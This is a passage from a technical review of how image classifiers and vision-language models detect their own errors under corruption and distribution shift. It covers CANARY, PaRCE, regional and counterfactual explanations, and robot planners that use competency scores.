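Suppose two images have the same MSP percentile, 0.50, but residual percentiles of 0.50 and 0.02. With a weight of 0.95 on the MSP, their combined values (after undoing the logarithm) are 0.50 and 0.43. With a weight of 0.70, they are 0.50 and 0.19. Shin and Kim choose this weight separately for each network, using only clean validation images. Because the method fits only one weight, it has little room to learn a relationship that fails under shift.

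The CANARY experiments covered five ImageNet networks on 77 shifted sets each, for 385 cases. Seventy-five of the sets came from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five strengths each. The other two were ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that are difficult to classify, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as drawings and sculptures. CANARY matched or improved on the MSP's excess AURC in 382 cases and its AUROC in 379. Its largest loss of AUROC was 0.0002.

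The gains were usually small too. The table gives the change in AUROC relative to the MSP.

| Network (weight on the MSP) | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (0.95) | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0014 | 0.0023 | 0.0017 |
| ResNet-50 (0.95) | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 0.0025 | 0.0062 |
| ConvNeXt-B (0.80) | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.0044 | 0.0051 | 0.0135 | 0.0146 |
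| Swin-B (0.80) | 0.0068 | 0.0069 | 0.0065 | 0.0105 | 0.0113 | 0.0191 |
| EfficientNet-B4 (0.70) | 0.0045 | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0095 | 0.0156 | 0.0280 |

ImageNet-C groups brightness with weather corruptions, and contrast and pixelation with digital ones, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. Averaged over all 77 sets, the gain was 0.0008 for ViT-B/16 and 0.0088 for EfficientNet-B4. A gain of 0.0008 means CANARY correctly orders about one more pair in every 1,250.

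The count of 382 is therefore good evidence that CANARY seldom does worse than the MSP, but weak evidence that it improves on it by much. With a weight of 0.95, the score is so close to the MSP that it could hardly do much worse. The 385 cases are also far from independent, because the corrupted sets reuse the same photographs.

The gains from CANARY were larger for networks whose MSP ranked errors on clean images poorly. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version with the better MSP gained 0.08 percentage points of AUROC under shift, and the other gained 0.42. A user can therefore estimate from clean images whether CANARY is worth adding. It needs little time or storage in any case, at about 50 microseconds per image and 0.6 gigabytes of stored features for ViT-B/16.

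CANARY can't detect a damaged image whose features look typical of the wrong class, as Shin and Kim acknowledge. ALICE has the same limitation.

In a side experiment relevant to ALICE and PaRCE, they measured how badly a standard method reconstructed an image's features, converted the error into a survival value and multiplied it by the MSP. This lowered the AUROC for finding errors under shift by 5.6 to 10.6 percentage points on all four networks tested. The product closely resembles ALICE's score with survival values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that spread gives many correct predictions a low score. PaRCE's ID factor should do less harm on clean images, because its calibration usually keeps it close to 1 there.

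### Why the MSP is hard to beat

The small gains fit earlier results. In a large comparison of failure detectors, Jaeger and colleagues found that no method consistently beat the MSP across the datasets and shifts tested. Kalita and Singh cite a later benchmark on medical images under shift in which no score was best throughout.

In a newer comparison, Shin and Kim tested 18 methods besides CANARY and the MSP. On ViT-B/16, none of the 18 had a higher average AUROC under shift than the MSP's 0.854. A version of SIRC that combines the MSP with the length of a feature residual came closest overall. It matched or beat the MSP on excess AURC in 289 of the 385 cases, but its worst loss of AUROC was 0.039. The Trust Score, which Rajendran and LeVine had used as a baseline for ALICE, matched or beat the MSP on excess AURC in 130 cases.

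Distance scores were especially unreliable. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.81 on ConvNeXt-B but only 0.42 on ViT-B/16, where wrong predictions tended to look more familiar than correct ones. A similar reversal occurred with Pohland and Tomlin's damaged road signs. Whether a distance score works can therefore depend as much on the network as on the corruption.

The MSP probably does well because many errors fall near the boundary between two classes, where its value is low. On ObjectNet, however, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, a modified Mahalanobis distance beat the MSP on three of the five networks. On Swin-B, the distance had an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.794 for the MSP and 0.809 for CANARY. A distance score may be the better choice for some natural shifts, but checking this would require labelled images from the new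 setting.

These results don't contradict PaRCE's large lead over the MSP on altered images, because that test compared groups of images and not individual errors.

### Vision-language models under corruption

Given an image and a written question, a vision-language model answers in words. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of these models on 849 multiple-choice questions about clean images and about versions with 19 corruptions at five strengths. They applied the softmax to the logits of the answer options and treated the largest probability as the model's confidence.

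Corruption lowered the average accuracy from 52% to 45%. This was a net change, as 23% of the answers that had been correct became wrong and 10% of the wrong ones became correct. Blur was the corruption that most often made correct answers wrong. These rates overstate the usual effect of corruption, because Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers changed when smaller models were given corrupted images.

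For each answer, they measured the gap between confidence and correctness, which is one minus the confidence if the answer is right and the confidence itself if it is wrong. Among answers that changed from right to wrong, the average gap grew by 0.679. The models' average confidence in these new wrong answers was therefore at least 0.679, and it could be that low only if their confidence in every original answer was 1. If their average confidence was the same before and after, it was about 0.84.

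Average confidence fell by less than 0.01 for answers that stayed wrong and by about 0.02 for those that stayed right. A threshold on confidence would therefore miss many of the errors that corruption causes.

Sui and colleagues warn that these probabilities are uncalibrated and not comparable between models. The models were also relatively small open models from 2025 or earlier, such as Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, and much more capable ones have appeared since. The logits of the answer options are unavailable for many commercial models. An alternative is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but this costs more, and the counts depend on the prompt and sampling settings.

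## Finding the cause of a low score and acting on it

The right response to a low competency score depends on its cause. A car could photograph an overexposed sign again with a shorter exposure, but this wouldn't help with a 20 sign, because the classifier has no class for it. Pohland and Tomlin have tried two ways of finding the cause. One marks the unfamiliar parts of the image, and the other produces a similar image with a high score for comparison.

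### Scores for parts of an image

To score regions, Pohland and Tomlin use a standard algorithm to divide the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels. They then hide one segment at a time, and an inpainting network fills the hole using the rest of the image. They convert the average error inside the hole into a score between 0 and 1, in roughly the same way that PaRCE converts the loss for a whole image.

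Unlike an autoencoder, an inpainting network can't copy an unfamiliar object, because the object is hidden from it. This may be why the regional scores located the digit 2 on the "20" signs fairly well, even though the autoencoder had done little or nothing to help detect these signs. The advantage would shrink if a segment closely followed the digit's outline, because the shape of the hole would reveal the digit.

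The regional scores separated unfamiliar pixels from those in ordinary images very well on the lunar dataset, with an AUROC of 0.98. A threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar pixels flagged only 6% of the ordinary ones. On the speed-limit signs, the AUROC was 0.89, the best of the eight methods compared, but an equivalent threshold flagged 54% of the ordinary pixels. On the park photographs, the AUROC was only 0.74 and the threshold flagged 94% of the ordinary pixels. Pohland and Tomlin suspect the cause is the segmentation algorithm, which often divided the park photographs in odd places. That is plausible, because one of the other methods, which doesn't segment the image, had an AUROC of 0.92 on the same photographs.

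A regional score is better read as a measure of how familiar the region is than as a competency in the strict sense. Pohland and Tomlin calibrate these scores against the classifier's accuracy, but a patch of sky has no label of its own that could be right or wrong.

The inpainting method grew out of an earlier comparison, in which Pohland and Tomlin tested five ways of finding the regions that cause a low score. The table shows the share of pixels each method correctly marked as familiar or unfamiliar.

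| Method | How it works | Lunar | Speed limits | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Scores each cell of a grid as a separate image | 71% | 22% | 38% |
| Masking | Scores one segment with the rest of the image hidden | 84% | 48% | 35% |
| Perturbation | Alters one segment and checks whether the score rises | 84% | 84% | 38% |
| Gradients | Measures how strongly the score depends on each segment's pixels | 82% | 84% | 77% |
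| Reconstruction | Hides one segment and measures the inpainting error | 96% | 92% | 76% |

Reconstruction's 92% accuracy on the speed-limit signs is lower than a method would get by marking nothing as unfamiliar. The published rates imply that the 2 covers only about 3.5% of the pixels, so that method would be right about 96.5% of them. Reconstruction found 58% of the pixels in the 2, but roughly three quarters of the pixels it marked were outside the 2.

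Gradients show which pixels the competency score depends on, while inpainting error shows which regions are unfamiliar, whether or not they lowered the score. Averaging the two raised the accuracy in the park to 80%.

### Changes that affect the whole image

A regional map is useful when the cause of a low score occupies one part of the image, as an astronaut on the moon does. Overexposure, noise and pixelation affect the whole image, so if scores are low everywhere, the map doesn't show which of these is the cause.

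The map might also look normal. In an overexposed photograph, the pixels around a hole are overexposed too, so an inpainting network could fill the hole with white and make only a small error. Noise should cause larger errors, since the network can't predict the random values in the hole from the surrounding pixels. These expectations follow from the method, but Pohland and Tomlin tested the maps only on images with unfamiliar regions.

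### Counterfactual images

In April 2025, Pohland and Tomlin proposed a method for explaining low competency scores caused by changes in image properties such as brightness or noise. It produces a counterfactual, an image that resembles the original but has a high score. If the original is washed out and the counterfactual has normal brightness, overexposure is the likely cause of the low score.

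They compared five ways of generating counterfactuals:

- **Image gradient descent** changes the pixels in small steps that raise the score.
- **Feature gradient descent** does the same, but tries to preserve the classifier's features instead of the image's appearance.
- **Reconstruction** simply uses the copy made by PaRCE's autoencoder.
- **Latent gradient descent** adjusts the autoencoder's latent code until the decoded image has a high score.
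- **Latent nearest neighbour** finds the holdout image with the most similar latent code and decodes that code.

The first method minimises

L(x′) = −PaRCE(x′) + γ · d(x, x′)

where x is the original image, x′ is the counterfactual and d measures how different they look. A larger γ keeps the counterfactual closer to the original. The two other gradient methods replace d with a distance between features or latent codes.

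For each of the lunar and speed-limit datasets, Pohland and Tomlin collected 600 images with low scores, 100 for each of six causes: unfamiliar objects or signs, and changes in brightness, contrast, saturation, noise and pixelation. The altered images came from originals with high scores, so the alteration must have caused the low score. They counted a counterfactual as a success if its score was above the threshold.

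| Method | Success, lunar | Success, speed limits | Seconds per image (lunar, speed limits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image gradient descent | 80% | 98% | 1.2, 2.9 |
| Feature gradient descent | 81% | 96% | 3.2, 5.4 |
| Reconstruction | 89% | 75% | 0.005, 0.014 |
| Latent gradient descent | 98% | 100% | 1.0, 4.3 |
| Latent nearest neighbour | 99.5% | 91% | 0.007, 0.016 |

These rates are weak evidence that the counterfactuals reveal the cause, because the same estimator is used to flag the original image and to judge whether the counterfactual succeeds. The last three methods also use this estimator's autoencoder, which can probably reconstruct its own output with little error.

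On the speed-limit signs, image gradient descent raised the score above the threshold 98% of the time with almost no visible change. The results did worse than the damaged originals on a standard measure of realism. An image can therefore score above the threshold while still damaged.

The three autoencoder methods often corrected the visible problem by removing astronauts and noise, or by reducing excessive brightness and contrast. But they can also change what the image shows. In counterfactuals for the 20 sign, a familiar digit replaced the 2. An overexposed 80 sign could similarly become a clean 30 sign. Comparing the two images would still reveal the overexposure, but using the counterfactual in place of the original would be dangerous. Pohland and Tomlin didn't measure how often the classifier labels the counterfactuals correctly.

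### Explanations in words

A person can compare the two images, but an autonomous system needs software to do it. Pohland and Tomlin used the 11-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2, an openly available language model from 2024 that accepts images. They described the training images and the competency estimator to the model, then showed it the low-scoring image, alone or beside a counterfactual, and asked for a one-sentence explanation of the low confidence. They checked by hand whether each answer named the true cause.

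The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The ranges cover the three autoencoder methods, the only ones used in this test.

| Cause | Lunar, image alone | Lunar, with counterfactual | Speed limits, image alone | Speed limits, with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object or sign | 8 | 21–28 | 2 | 0–1 |
| Brightness | 1 | 7–10 | 4 | 12–21 |
| Contrast | 6 | 8–13 | 0 | 1–3 |
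| Saturation | 1 | 7–14 | 0 | 11–14 |
| Noise | 6 | 73–82 | 10 | 64–74 |
| Pixelation | 91 | 77–87 | 98 | 81 |
| Average | 19 | 35–37 | 19 | 29–31 |

Without a counterfactual, the model was little more accurate than if it had always answered "pixelation", which would be correct for 17% of the images because pixelation is one of six causes. In the published examples, it described both an overexposed 120 sign and a noisy sign as pixelated when given no counterfactual. The 91% and 98% accuracies on pixelated images probably reflect this tendency more than any ability to recognise the cause. Adding a counterfactual seems to have weakened the tendency, which would explain why accuracy on pixelated images fell.

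Most of the improvement came from noisy images, which account for about two thirds of the net gain on the lunar images and more than four fifths on the signs. The model still failed to identify the cause in at least 79% of the images with altered brightness. It also described things that weren't there, such as a small blue object in an oversaturated image, and once gave low contrast as the cause when the contrast was too high. Today's much stronger models would probably do better, but Pohland and Tomlin tested only this one.

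They also fine-tuned the model for each dataset on 3,000 more images, 500 per cause. This raised average accuracy to 96–98% on the lunar images and to at least 99.5% on the signs. The counterfactuals no longer helped. On the lunar images, accuracy was 98% without them and 96% or 97% with them.

However, the training images were modified in the same ways as the test images, and a program gave each one a stock explanation based on its known cause, such as "The original image is over-saturated." The fine-tuned model therefore had to match six kinds of image to six kinds of explanation, all familiar from training. It may have learned to recognise these artificial changes, an ability that might not extend to real sensor noise or to a photograph that is both dark and blurred. Testing it on real overexposed photographs and on images with two faults would help settle this.

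For some causes, a language model may be unnecessary. Counting the pixels at full brightness, for example, is a cheap way to detect overexposure.

### A rover that avoids unfamiliar regions

In their navigation experiment, Pohland and Tomlin tested whether competency scores could keep a simulated lunar rover from hitting astronauts, ladders and a habitat, none of which had appeared in its training images. The baseline planner ignored competency and chose the path that made the best progress towards the goal from 128 sampled paths. Five other planners used the overall score, the regional scores or both, and treated any score below 0.8 as low.

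Some of these planners made the rover back up and turn when the score was low. Others projected each possible path onto the regional map, rejected any that crossed a low-scoring region, and chose the best remaining path. If none remained, the rover backed up and turned.

Each planner had ten trials in each of five scenarios. The figures in brackets are averages of the paper's per-scenario results, given where they differ from its summary.

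| Scores used | Response | Reached the goal | Collided at least once | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 70% | 70 s |
| Overall | Turn | 10% | 4% | 83 s |
| Regional | Turn | 90% (84%) | 10% (8%) | 66 s (72 s) |
| Regional | Choose another path | 88% (92%) | 8% (16%) | 67 s |
| Both | Turn | 88% (76%) | 2% (10%) | 66 s (71 s) |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% (92%) | 4% (14%) | 64 s (65 s) |

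The overall score prevented nearly all collisions, but the rover ran out of time in 90% of the trials because the score doesn't indicate which way to turn. Regional scores solved most of this problem. When the rover had to drive between two sets of ladders, of the planners that used both scores, the one that turned never reached the goal, while the one that chose another path reached it in nine of ten trials.

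Every scenario had the same number of trials, so the summary should match the scenario results, but it does so only for the first two of the six planners. As a result, the collision rate of the supposedly best planner is either 4% or 14%. Both are far below the baseline's 70%, so the main result holds, but the ranking of the four planners with regional scores is uncertain.

The experiment didn't test image corruption, since low scores came only from unfamiliar objects in otherwise clean images. Pohland and Tomlin acknowledge that their planners assume some region of the image is responsible for a low score. If overexposure lowered the regional scores everywhere, the planner that uses both overall and regional scores to choose a path would reject every path, and the rover would keep backing up and turning. If the regional scores stayed normal, the rover would drive on despite the low overall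 score.

Pohland has since completed a doctorate at Berkeley under Tomlin. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of that year's theses, gives the title, *Confidence-Aware Planning for the Safe Deployment of Deep Learning-Enabled Robot Navigation Systems*, but no results.

### Learning from a robot's own failures

PaRCE lowers the score of anything its autoencoder reconstructs badly, including harmless things. A robot can instead learn which kinds of images have led to failures. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues built such a system for a robot that estimates distances with two ordinary cameras (*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, 2021).

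They trained it in two stages. First, one network learned to predict which parts of an image would produce wrong distances. A separate depth camera supplied the correct distances, so nobody had to label these errors by hand. Then two more networks learned which errors tended to precede a failure, using recordings in which a human operator had marked the failures. The planner uses the predicted failure probability to weigh a short, risky route against a longer, safer one.

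Rabiee and colleagues compared this planner with one that counts past failures at each location. They tested both in places that the training data did not include.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with introspective perception | Completed by counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in an indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Robot on one floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated car | 100 | 97% | 83% |

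The main advantage is that the robot can avoid a location without first failing there. Learning in two stages also mattered, because a single network that predicted failures directly from whole images did about as well in a familiar setting but much worse in a new one.

The system still depends on the failures in its training data. It correctly predicted more than 70% of each kind of failure in the simulated test environment, and most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from the training examples. The failures came from causes such as reflective surfaces and obstacles without texture. The experiments didn't vary brightness or noise systematically.

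The way the planner combines evidence could also make it overconfident. For each stretch of the route, it updates the odds of failure by

new log odds = log odds from the latest image + old log odds − initial log odds

If the initial failure probability is 1% and each of two consecutive images would alone raise it to 70%, the estimate after both is 99.8%. This calculation assumes that the images are independent, but two photographs of the same blank wall are largely the same evidence. Groß and colleagues found a similar problem when they multiplied error probabilities across successive photographs of a road sign.

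### Correcting the image or taking another

Pohland and Tomlin suggest that a system could correct an image's brightness before classifying it, but they leave this to future work. Such corrections should work best for dimming and low contrast, which are almost completely reversible, and worst for overexposure and pixelation, which destroy detail.

Correcting an image with an autoencoder can introduce a digit that wasn't there, which multiplying every pixel by the same factor can't do. If the autoencoder turned the overexposed 80 into a clean 30, the classifier would repeat its mistake and the competency score would probably be high. A fair test would therefore measure the classifier's accuracy on the corrected images rather than the rise in the score.

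A system that keeps correcting an image until it gets a high score would also accept more wrong labels than you would expect from its threshold. If a misread sign has a 5% chance of passing the threshold after each correction, and the attempts are independent, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

When an image is overexposed, taking a new photograph is better than correcting the old one because a shorter exposure can record the missing strokes. The best evidence for using several photographs comes from Groß and colleagues, who reduced errors by taking a majority vote across each series, even though all the photographs in a series had the same weather and dirt. Changing the exposure in response to a low score might help more, but none of these experiments tested that.

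### Handing over or falling back

A person can help if there is time to intervene and enough information to judge what the image shows. Rabiee and colleagues treat a robot stuck because it wrongly detected an obstacle as a failure that an operator can fix, unlike a collision. A driver who can see the road sign directly may be able to read it, but a remote operator who sees only an overexposed photograph of it may do no better than the classifier.

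False alarms could also overwhelm the person. Suppose one image in a hundred is badly damaged, and a threshold flags 83% of those images and 12% of the rest, the limits calculated earlier for PaRCE on the altered speed-limit signs. Of 1,000 images, the system would hand over about 8 badly damaged ones and 119 others, so only about one in fifteen of the images handed over would be badly damaged. There might be fewer false alarms with clean photographs than with those altered signs.

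Stopping avoids most errors but can make a system useless, as it did for the rover that had only an overall score. A slower fallback may be a better compromise. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a robot that uses a neural network in familiar surroundings and returns to a simpler, safe behaviour in unfamiliar ones. In familiar surroundings, it drove 50% faster than a robot that always used the safe behaviour.

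Another option is to build a safety margin into every decision. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) do this with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a margin that is large enough with a chosen probability. They aim to give statistical safety assurances for robots in new environments. Like a certified threshold, a standard conformal guarantee holds only if the new conditions resemble those in the calibration data, so it wouldn't automatically cover a sudden loss of exposure control.

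If a car can't read a speed-limit sign, stopping in traffic could be more dangerous than misreading the sign. The car could instead ignore the classifier's new label, slow down if necessary, and use map data or the last confirmed limit until it gets a better view.
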